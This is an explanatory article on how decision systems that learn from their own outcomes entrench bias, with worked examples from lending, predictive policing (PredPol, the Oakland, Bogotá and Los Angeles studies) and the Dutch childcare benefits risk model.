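# How learning systems entrench bias when they learn from their own decisions

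## Why a system that learns from its own decisions can stay wrong

Banks, employers, tax offices and advertisers use software that learns from past cases to decide whom to lend to, interview, inspect or show an advertisement. Such a system often keeps learning after its release. It makes a decision, records the outcome, updates its estimates and decides again. This cycle, in which decisions shape the data the system learns from next, is called a feedback loop. It matters for fairness because the resulting record is not a neutral sample of the world. If the system starts with a wrong estimate about a group of people, its decisions may keep out of the record the cases that would correct that estimate. "Bias" here means that a system treats groups unequally, or makes more or worse errors about one group than about another.

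*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. A lender, for example, starts by putting a model into use. People apply, and the lender sees each applicant's financial history. The model turns that history into a score, and the lender accepts everyone above a threshold. The lender later finds out who repays, but only among the people it accepted. It then retrains the model on what it has seen, and the cycle starts again.

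The problem arises in the last step before retraining, when the system learns the outcome only for the people or places it chose. This is called selective feedback, and it is very common. A bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, an employer never sees the work of a rejected candidate, and a police force records little crime on streets it does not patrol.

Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which every applicant would repay. Applicants differ in one feature, which equals 1 for a tenth of them and −1 for the rest. The model multiplies the feature by a weight between zero and some maximum, and the lender accepts any score of zero or above. If the lender could see everybody's outcomes, the best weight would be zero, and it would accept everybody. But if the weight starts above zero, the lender accepts only the favoured tenth, all of whom repay, and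 retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The model then gives the other nine tenths, who would also repay, the lowest score it can, and the lender rejects them. More loans to the favoured tenth would not correct this.

### Three trial loans

That model began with an unlucky weight, but chance can do the same damage to a lender who begins with no opinion. Suppose the lender grants each new group three trial loans and permanently refuses the group if fewer than two are repaid, and that 80% of borrowers in every group repay. All three borrowers default with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and exactly one repays with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096, so the lender shuts out a good group with probability 0.104. Given two identical groups, the chance that the lender ends up refusing exactly one of them is 2 × 0.104 × 0.896, or about 19%. The lender's records for the refused group would then show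 two or three defaults out of three loans, which would seem to justify the refusal.

After three loans, the estimates are unbiased, averaging exactly 80% across many such lenders. The distortion arises afterwards, when only some lenders continue. Their estimates settle at 80%, even if they initially overestimated the group because all three loans were repaid. The estimates of lenders who stopped stay at 33% or zero. The average over all lenders therefore drops to about 75%, and the whole shortfall comes from groups that got no further loans.

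A longer trial lowers the probability of a wrongful shut-out, but it is still 0.086 with nine loans and a bar of six repayments, and about 0.026 with thirty loans and a bar of twenty. Small groups are most at risk because they supply few early cases.

### Errors that correct themselves and errors that do not

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the asymmetry in the example the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat once on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold. They argue that any process that repeats its successes is biased against options that look worse at first than they are. An option that looks too good gets more trials, which bring the estimate down, but an option that looks too bad gets no more trials, so its estimate stays too low. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label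 Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, describe the same effect in lending, where defaults correct wrong acceptances but wrong rejections are self-fulfilling, because the lender never sees whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

This can happen even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true value is zero. A first average of +1 is expected to shrink to 1/6, because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 is expected to shrink only to −2/3. If single results vary with a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141 instead of zero, and about 59% of learners end below the true value. Better statistical methods only partly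 fix this. Learners who weigh evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option when results and prior expectations both follow a bell curve. More sampling corrects the error, so a learner who samples the option less often will still recover eventually, unless they stop sampling it altogether.

Good field evidence shows this pattern in people. In *Learning to Discriminate on the Job*, Benson and Lepage (2025) followed 7,615 new hiring managers at a large US retailer between 2009 and 2016. Black and white recruits left at similar rates, with 21% and 19% quitting or losing their jobs within three months. But when a manager's first Black recruits left that early, the manager's Black hiring fell by around 14% over the next three rounds of hiring and by 5% over the three after that, a span of 12 to 15 months. Good first experiences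 had no lasting effect, and neither did bad ones with white recruits.

Prior prejudice does not seem to explain the effect. If it did, the managers concerned should have been slow to hire their first Black worker, and their bad experiences should have come in runs, but Benson and Lepage found neither pattern. The fading of the effect also fits Denrell's partial avoidance, since most of these managers did go on to hire some Black workers. Lepage (2024), in *Experience-Based Discrimination*, found support for the same asymmetry in an experimental labour market.

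Researchers who study repeated choice see this as a conflict between exploitation, which means repeating what has worked, and exploration, which means trying a less familiar option to learn about it. The lender above explores for three loans and then only exploits. More exploration would prevent the trap, but it would also lead to some bad loans, because some groups or applicants really are bad risks and the lender cannot tell in advance which. The method of Pacchiano and colleagues adds each new applicant to the training data as if that person had already repaid, retrains the model, and lends if the retrained model predicts repayment. Real defaults eventually outweigh these assumed repayments, but somebody has to bear the losses, and *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) identifies a higher rate of wrong acceptances as a drawback of such optimism.

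### Inherited and emergent bias

A loop can entrench a bias from any source, but the source affects what a remedy must do. Inherited bias is unequal treatment that a system picks up from its training data or its designers. Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2025), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, model a mainstream bank that begins with one such error. The bank knows that two groups are equally profitable on average, but it overestimates how much the minority's repayments vary. Because it must keep the risk of a large loss below a fixed limit, it refuses to lend to the minority and never gathers the repayment data that would show the true variation. A subprime lender serves the minority at higher rates, and only that lender sees how the loans turn out.

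Emergent bias needs no such starting error. A system can develop it from its own experience even when the groups do not differ, as in the three-loan example. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, Komiyama and Noda (2020) prove that it can arise among firms that have no prejudice, share all their hiring records and always pick the candidate with the best predicted skill. In their model, the outcome depends on the mix of candidates. If every opening has one candidate from each group, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that an underestimated minority candidate gets the job, and the firms correct their error. But when one minority candidate competes against many from the majority, someone from the majority nearly always looks better, so the firms may never hire from the minority again. The theorem requires more majority candidates per opening than the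 base-2 logarithm of the number of hires, which is only about ten for a thousand hires and twenty for a million.

People can also stay wrong when they learn from their own decisions. *Inaccurate Stereotypes from Adaptive Exploration* (2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,404 participants, in which sensible-looking exploration alone produced false impressions of groups that did not differ. Language models have formed new stereotypes in a similar way in a simulated hiring game.

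### Five places where a decision can feed back

Selective feedback is one of several ways a decision can feed back into the system that made it. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five feedback loops by what the decision changes. They simulated each loop on an imaginary platform that recommends one item to two groups of users. In every run except the one for the feature loop, group 1 was on average more interested in the item than group 2.

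| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Group 2 shrinks from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | Interests drift to opposite extremes |
| Feature | The measurements the system sees | A repaid loan raises a credit score | An initial underestimate of group 2 disappears |
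| Model | The data for retraining | A hiring tool learns only about the people hired | Errors vanish quickly for group 1, slowly for group 2 |
| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Predictions settle about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

In these runs, the sampling, individual and outcome loops created or increased bias, while the feature loop reduced it. These effects depend on the set-up. The feature loop reduced bias because the system kept receiving new, accurate measurements for everyone. In lending, a score may change only after an approval, in which case the same loop would leave a refused applicant's score unchanged.

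Selective feedback arises in the model loop, and that loop's fairly mild result should be treated with some caution. The errors about group 2 shrank because measurement noise occasionally lifted a member of the group over the threshold, and the platform learned from the outcome. This was unplanned exploration, and a lender that never makes such mistakes doesn't benefit from it. The loops can also occur together, and Pagan and colleagues point out that lending can contain all five.

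### Correction from outside the loop

If a loop keeps out evidence of its own errors, it needs external correction, which is evidence, review or a constraint from outside the loop that can change the system's estimates or actions. External correction takes four forms.

The most direct remedy is a random check, meaning a case picked by lot rather than by the system. In the three-loan example, suppose a group is stuck at one repayment out of three. Eight further loans chosen by lot, repaid at the usual 80%, would raise the expected estimate from 0.33 to 0.67, back over the lender's bar. Real data of this kind are rare because they cost money to collect. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from a micro-lender that approved a set of loans at random. It showed that testing a credit model only on previously accepted clients makes the model look better than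 it is. It also found that inferring how rejected applicants would have behaved brought only modest gains, so inference is a weak substitute for observing the outcomes.

A second form is a person who can overrule a decision. A loan officer who approves someone the model rejected treats that applicant fairly and also supplies an outcome the model would never have seen. But the reviewer needs independent grounds, because anyone who consults only the system's record will find it persuasive. People who rely on their own few cases are misled in the same way, as the managers at the US retailer were. Overruling can also add a new kind of selection. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff reject applicants because of a court judgment that the model does not consider, so those applicants' outcomes are missing for a reason the model cannot account for.

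An audit measures a system's results by group, but it changes nothing until somebody acts on it. Auditors must also choose a measure, and measures can conflict even when a system makes no errors. If 80% of one group's applicants would repay and 60% of another's, a lender that predicts repayment perfectly still approves the groups at different rates. To equalise the rates, it must refuse some applicants who would repay or accept some who would not. Selective feedback makes the choice of measure harder. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that approval rates need no outcome data. But measures that depend on repayment cover only accepted applicants, who can look alike across groups even when the applicants as a whole do not.

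Finally, somebody can change the system's objective or put a constraint on it. Valdrighi and colleagues keep rejected applicants in the calculation, assign each a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model against the worst case within that range. In their lending simulation, the resulting model performed almost as well as one that saw every outcome. In Bouyamourn and Tolbert's model, a limited guarantee against losses lets the bank lend until it has learned the true risk, after which it no longer needs the guarantee. Komiyama and Noda likewise design a hiring subsidy that stops once firms have enough data, with a total cost that barely grows with the size of the market. They are less sure about the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist. It gives underestimated candidates a chance to show more of their ability, but it can also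 keep skilled majority candidates from being hired, so they prefer it as a temporary measure.

All of these results come from models and simulations. Pagan and colleagues observe that fairness constraints that work at first often work less well after several rounds of decisions. For that reason, the systematic review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) included only studies that had tested a remedy over more than one round of the feedback loop.

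## Predictive policing: patrols that produce their own evidence

Place-based predictive policing uses a statistical model to help decide where officers patrol. The model takes the crimes recorded over recent months or years and ranks small areas by how much crime it expects in each. Officers then spend time in the top-ranked areas, and the crime they find there is added to the records used for the next ranking. This feedback is selective, like a bank's feedback from its borrowers, except that the public also reports crime, so the police hear about some crime in places they do not patrol. Much of the argument about predictive policing is about how far those reports can correct for this feedback loop.

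The best-studied system is PredPol, which a US company of the same name, founded in 2012, sold to police forces. It divided a city into squares of 500 by 500 feet and used only the type, place and time of past crimes. Its model came from seismology, where one earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For each square, the model predicts the crime rate at time t as

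λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the times tᵢ of earlier crimes in that square. The background rate μ stays constant, θ is the number of further crimes that each crime is expected to set off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary immediately raises the expected rate by 0.03 crimes a day. That increase halves every seven days and adds up to 0.3 crimes in total. The idea is plausible, since burglars return to the same streets and gang violence provokes retaliation.

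But the analogy with earthquakes fails because the data are collected differently. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes, seismographs are everywhere and pick up an earthquake wherever it happens. Police records depend on where officers go and on who calls them. Someone carrying drugs adds a term to the sum only if an officer is in that square to find them.

### Drug crime in Oakland

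Finding out how much police records bias such a model requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used a US health survey to estimate illegal drug use in Oakland, California. They applied the survey's results to a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents with the city's demographic make-up. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

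Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This bias was inherited from the police records and arose without a feedback loop.

Lum and Isaac added the loop in a second simulation. Wherever the algorithm sent patrols, they increased the recorded crimes by 20% and fed the extra crimes into the next days' predictions. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares and those for the others kept widening. However, the 20% was an assumption. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, pointed out that the study did not use predictions that any police force had received.

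### Two areas and one officer

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the long-run effect of such a loop. They reduced the problem to one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and each black ball for one in area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in both areas. At first, it includes only crimes the officer finds, with no reports from anyone else.

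If the two areas have equal crime rates but the urn starts with three red balls and one black, the next ball added will be red with probability 3/4, because the officer is three times as likely to visit A. The expected share of red balls afterwards is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5, which is 3/4 again, so the share has no tendency to move towards one half. It eventually settles, since each new ball changes it less than the one before, but the final value is random, drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With three red and one black, A ends up with most of the patrols in 87.5% of cases.

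When the system starts with a long record, chance has little effect on where it sends patrols, but past differences in recorded crime become permanent. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If the true rates in those areas were equal, the first would still get about 62% of the two areas' patrols indefinitely, give or take three percentage points.

Unequal crime rates have a more drastic effect. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B should get 52.4% of the patrols. When the urn starts out evenly split, the next ball added is for B with probability 52.4%. But once B holds 52.4% of the balls, that probability rises to 54.8%, because B now has more patrols as well as a higher crime rate. B's share tends to keep rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1.

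The theorem gives the eventual split of patrols but not how quickly the urn approaches it, which in this example is extremely slowly. Ignoring random variation, an urn that starts with 100 crimes from each area would give B 60% of the patrols after about 14,000 recorded crimes, and 90% only after more than three trillion. The shift is faster when the crime rates differ more. It is also faster when old records are dropped, because each new crime then makes up a larger share of the remaining data. PredPol did use a limited window of past data.

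In the Oakland simulation, each ball therefore had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, which justifies sending 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%, of patrols to the first. Within 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of the urn was heading for 100%. The same happened when Ensign and colleagues compared the first area with a randomly chosen one that had 2.36 estimated incidents a day but only seven in the police record.

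Reports from residents change this a good deal. Suppose that they come in at the true rate from both areas, and that the system gives reported and discovered crimes half the weight each. On a day when the officer visits the first area, the record gains 3.69 weighted crimes there and 1.41 in the second area, where only reports count. On a day when the officer visits the second area, the gains are 1.845 and 2.82. If a share x of patrols goes to the first area, its average daily gain is 1.845 + 1.845x, and the two areas together gain 4.665 + 0.435x. The system settles when the first area's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols:

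x = (1.845 + 1.845x) / (4.665 + 0.435x), or 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0.

The solution is x ≈ 0.599, so the first area gets 59.9% of patrols instead of the 56.7% it should have. Solving the same equation for other weights shows how much the result depends on the reports.

| Weight given to residents' reports | First area's share, against the second-busiest area | First area's share, against the random area |
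|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 100% (the correct share) | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Drug possession belongs near the top of this table because few people report it, and burglary near the bottom because the police usually learn of it from the victim.

### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues also propose a repair, which is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded in the places officers visit most. Suppose A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 90% of the patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes on 900 visits to A and 10 crimes on 100 visits to B. The repaired system drops each discovery in A with probability 90% and each discovery in B with probability 10%. On average, nine crimes remain from each area, which correctly suggests that their crime rates are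 equal. The urn model applies this repair by drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime and recording the crime only if the two colours differ.

Survey statisticians get the same result with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being included. The 90 crimes in A count as 90/0.9 = 100 and the 10 in B as 10/0.1 = 100, the numbers an officer would have found by spending all 1,000 days in each area. Weighting keeps every record, whereas the discarding rule throws away 82 out of 100. But the estimate for B is based on only ten crimes, so a few more or fewer would change it a lot.

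Residents' reports need no such filter, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. The repaired system has to give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. With these changes, the simulated urns moved to the correct shares. The repair also worked on PredPol's algorithm without changing its internal workings, since it only filters the incoming data. In 300 simulated years, the unrepaired algorithm's predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right split. The repaired predictions stayed around the right split, though they were still noisy.

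The repair requires every area to have some chance of a visit and the force to know that chance, conditions a real police force would struggle to meet. In the simulation, the officer's destination was chosen at random, but PredPol's customers sent officers to the squares with the highest scores. A square just below the cut-off had no chance of a directed patrol that day, and no weight can make up for the missing visit. Sending a few patrols to randomly chosen squares would help, much as random checks help tax offices.

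The repair also requires officers to be equally good at finding crime everywhere. If crime is equal but officers search people more readily in A, and so find crime on 20% of visits there and 10% in B, the repaired system will send two-thirds of the patrols to A, because it has learned how often officers find crime rather than how often crime occurs. Finally, the model assumes that patrols do not change the amount of crime, although they are meant to reduce it.

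### Real patrols in Los Angeles and elsewhere

PredPol had a good answer to the Oakland study. The company said it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests, and relied mainly on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) defended the study in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, replying that the main point did not depend on the drug estimates. HRDAG argued that if patrols find additional crime wherever the algorithm sends them, even a perfectly representative record will become unrepresentative. That is correct, but it does not show whether patrols do find additional crime of the kinds the algorithm counts.

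In a field trial in Los Angeles between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map with 20 squares to patrol. Each map came at random from either PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests over 510 such days and found no significant difference between algorithm and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise either. Inside the marked squares, arrests were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was recorded crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

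This trial provides better evidence about arrests than any simulation, but little evidence about the loop. It compared an algorithm with analysts, who may have had the same biases. The two methods also alternated in the same divisions, so crimes that officers recorded on an algorithm day were in the files when an analyst drew the next map. Any gradual distortion of the record would have affected both kinds of day, so the comparison could not have detected it. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased in the first place, and that they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, were also co-founders and directors of PredPol.

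*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examined the loop more directly by studying what happened inside the squares. In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime predictions. This changed the squares on the officers' maps, but the software kept calculating the old squares in the background. Jabri could therefore compare squares that officers were told to patrol with squares that the old settings would have picked but the maps no longer showed.

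Sending the squares to officers reduced serious property and violent crime by about 30%, or roughly three incidents per thousand squares per shift. But calls about gunshots, which PredPol also used as an input, rose by about 0.6 per thousand. Patrols therefore added to the gunshot data that helped direct them, but reduced the data on burglary, robbery and assault. On these figures, patrols reduced the total number of incidents in PredPol's data, the opposite of what would happen in a runaway loop.

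This kind of loop can also mislead, because a model that cannot distinguish a safe street from a well-patrolled one may withdraw officers from places where they are preventing crime. Jabri also found uneven benefits and burdens. Arrests for serious violent crime fell among white people but not among Black people, and there was weaker evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. PredPol did not use traffic incidents in that jurisdiction, but if it had, the extra incidents would have fed back into its predictions. The study is limited because Jabri knew where officers had been told to go but not where they went.

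### Crimes that nobody reports

The case for relying on victims' reports assumes that victims everywhere are about equally likely to call the police. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, examined what happens when reporting rates differ. They used a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%.

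Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the rest. Each day, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime. In Usaquén, the district with the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate, it picked only 20.4% as many squares as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it picked 126.1% as many as it should have. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar disparities, so the aftershock formula was not the cause.

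Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of flagged squares per district closer to the truth, but the flagged squares were often the wrong ones. This correction raises every prediction in a district by the same factor, so it cannot show which streets had the unreported crimes. Finding those streets would take a reliable survey of each of several hundred small areas.

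This simulation has no loop, because the patrols do not affect the data. Still, the simulation undermines the main protection against the loop. In the Oakland example, suppose residents of the second area reported crime only half as often as residents of the first. A system that used only residents' reports would then send 3.69/(3.69 + 1.41), or 72%, of patrols to the first area instead of 56.7%. The repair of Ensign and colleagues would not help, because it treats the reports as accurate.

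It is harder to predict who would lose out. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Akpinar and colleagues found no clear link between a district's wealth and its reporting rate. In the United States, some research finds less reporting in poor neighbourhoods, but one study found that assaults were most likely to be reported when both attacker and victim were Black.

Reporting can also depend on how the police behave. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents' willingness to report crime depended more on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate than on whether they saw them as effective. Akpinar and colleagues review studies in which people whom the police had previously approached were less likely to report later crimes, especially if they were African American or poor. This suggests a different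 loop, in which heavy policing discourages reports, so a neighbourhood with a lot of crime comes to look safe. Its residents would then get too little police protection.

### Place-based prediction after PredPol

PredPol is now mostly of historical interest. Los Angeles dropped it, and the police chief cited budget problems during the COVID-19 pandemic, while Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban predictive policing, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The company renamed itself Geolitica in March 2021. That December, The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) presented the first independent analysis of the software's real output, covering more than 5.9 million predictions for dozens of US police forces. The targeted neighbourhoods differed persistently from the others in race and income, so the evidence of unequal targeting no longer comes only from simulations.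 But the pattern alone cannot show how much was due to the feedback loop, to older bias in the records or to real differences in crime.

The evidence that such software reduces crime is also mixed. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) concludes that stricter tests have tended to find smaller benefits. Atlanta reported falls in crime of 8% and 9% in two pilot zones, but a randomised trial of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite larger reductions from a trial in Pittsburgh, where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. They also cite just four arrests in 20,000 patrols, too few for arrests to distort a model much.

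Predictive policing is still in use, although its best-known product is not. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists a knife-crime prediction model at West Midlands Police as a deployed example. It also warns that arrests are a poor measure of offending and that relying on them can keep sending officers back to the same places. SPRITE+ Hub's *Policing and AI*, a page from a UK research network, lists crime hot spot prediction among current police pilots and applications.

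A police force that gives up prediction still has to send its officers somewhere, but critics have usually compared prediction with an ideal. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot mapping, which directs patrols to where recorded crime has been densest. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, and detected crimes were added to the next day's data.

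Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. But its bias grew faster, so its advantage might not last beyond the 300 days. In some settings, the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the city and its records, and Semsar and colleagues recommend that each city run its own simulation before using such a system.

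Their simulation treats Baltimore's police records as the true pattern of crime, so its benchmark omits any crimes the police never heard about. Any city following this advice would face the same problem. The simulation also assumes that people report either 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood or none at all, which rules out the differences between neighbourhoods that mattered in Bogotá. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) tackles the problem of missing crimes by auditing the records themselves. It uses a model to match areas with similar crime patterns, then looks for areas whose records differ from those of their peers. A mismatch can show a force where to look more closely, but not how much crime is missing or why.

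## The Dutch childcare benefits model: a self-learning risk score without effective review

In the Netherlands, the state pays part of working parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so an error in an application can become a debt. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used software called the risk classification model to choose which new or changed applications an official should check before payment. The officials' findings then became examples for retraining the model, and, as with police patrols, those findings depended partly on where the authority had looked.

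The model was part of a scandal in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International described the model as racial profiling by a self-learning algorithm. Official documents published since confirm that nationality raised people's scores, but they also show that the role of self-learning was more complicated than that description suggests.

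### How the model scored applications

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The model compared each application with past examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. A scorecard gave points for each indicator, and the total gave a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month, officials checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. According to the official study *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2022), they made about 26,000 such checks on childcare applications from 2014 to 2019, or roughly 370 a month.

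One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Dutch nationals with a second nationality counted as Dutch, while anyone without Dutch nationality got a higher score. In a November 2021 letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the finance ministry gave two reasons for this. A gang had recently used people brought over from Bulgaria to defraud the benefits system, and staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The model therefore inherited this bias from earlier cases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (November 2021) it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

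The process was less autonomous than the term "self-learning" suggests. Staff regularly added new examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the software recalculated each indicator's weight and cut-offs. It might detect, for instance, that errors became more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home. But staff chose which indicators the software could use and removed those that no longer helped.

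### From a high score to a debt

A hypothetical single mother without Dutch nationality earns €15,000 a year, close to the average for the applicants the model selected, and applies for more hours of childcare. Her income, the long hours, the lack of a partner and her nationality all help push her application towards the top of that month's list. The authority keeps paying her old amount but holds back the increase. If she were a new applicant, she might wait several months for any money.

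An official asks her to prove that she works enough hours and has paid her share of the fees. Suppose she has received €12,000 in benefits and is €200 behind on her share. Until October 2019, the official could declare the whole claim invalid, stop the benefit and demand back the full €12,000. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect.

Amnesty found that parents whom the authority had labelled as fraudsters, and who owed more than €3,000, also got an unverified label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage.

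### Why the officials did not correct the model

An official reviewed every selected application, so on paper the system had a safeguard. But officials were asked to check only the applications, not the model, and they saw neither the risk score nor the reasons for it. This prevented them from simply deferring to the score, a danger that researchers have tested with hiring tools. However, an official who cleared one foreign applicant after another had no way of knowing that nationality had helped to select them.

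The officials also had reason to find something wrong. Amnesty, citing the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, reports that the authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. The strict rules made this easy, because a small omission could justify recovering a whole year's benefit. The officials' findings were therefore poor independent evidence of whether the model had been right.

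People further from the daily work did not review the model effectively either. A deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator as early as 2013, but after an explanation accepted that the rules were not discriminatory by design, though they could be in effect. In 2017, the tax authority told the data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, and it withdrew that statement only in 2019. The ministry admits that staff evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield but did not properly examine who it was selecting until late 2019, more than six years after it began running.

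### Testing the "discriminatory loop"

Amnesty argued in its announcement of the report, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, that self-learning reproduced the flaws in the system's design. It said this created a "discriminatory loop" in which the system flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones.

The ministry's November letter confirms that staff retrained the model on applications it had selected, which created a feedback loop. In a second letter, in December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën described two other sources of training data. The first training in 2013 used cases from a register of suspected fraud. Later, the authority put about half the people in that register's successor on a watch list, officials checked every application or change those people submitted, and the results also went into the training data. Suspicions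 that staff had recorded by hand could therefore shape what the model learned.

It is less clear whether the loop increased the bias against non-Dutch applicants. The ministry says that the nationality indicator lost influence over the years because the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens confirmed the removal from the scorecards, but the explanation for it came from the tax authority. No records exist of the model's training before March 2016, so nobody can trace what happened to the indicator in the first three years.

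The ministry's account is plausible because an inspector, unlike a bank, collects more evidence about a group it distrusts, and accurate checks will show that the suspicion was exaggerated. The inspector instead lacks evidence about the people it trusts.

That can still keep a bias going. Suppose 10% of applications from both groups contain errors, but the model starts with estimates of 20% for non-Dutch and 5% for Dutch applicants, and officials check only the group with the higher estimate. A thousand accurate checks would find about 100 errors and lower the non-Dutch estimate to around 10%. But the Dutch estimate would stay at 5%, so officials would continue to check only non-Dutch applicants. Checking 500 Dutch applications at random would find about 50 errors and raise the Dutch estimate to around 10% as well.

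The real model learned from a wider range of cases than this. Most of the people it selected were Dutch, and the ministry says that officials also reviewed some applications chosen at random. But the ministry did not say how many, which makes the loop hard to judge.

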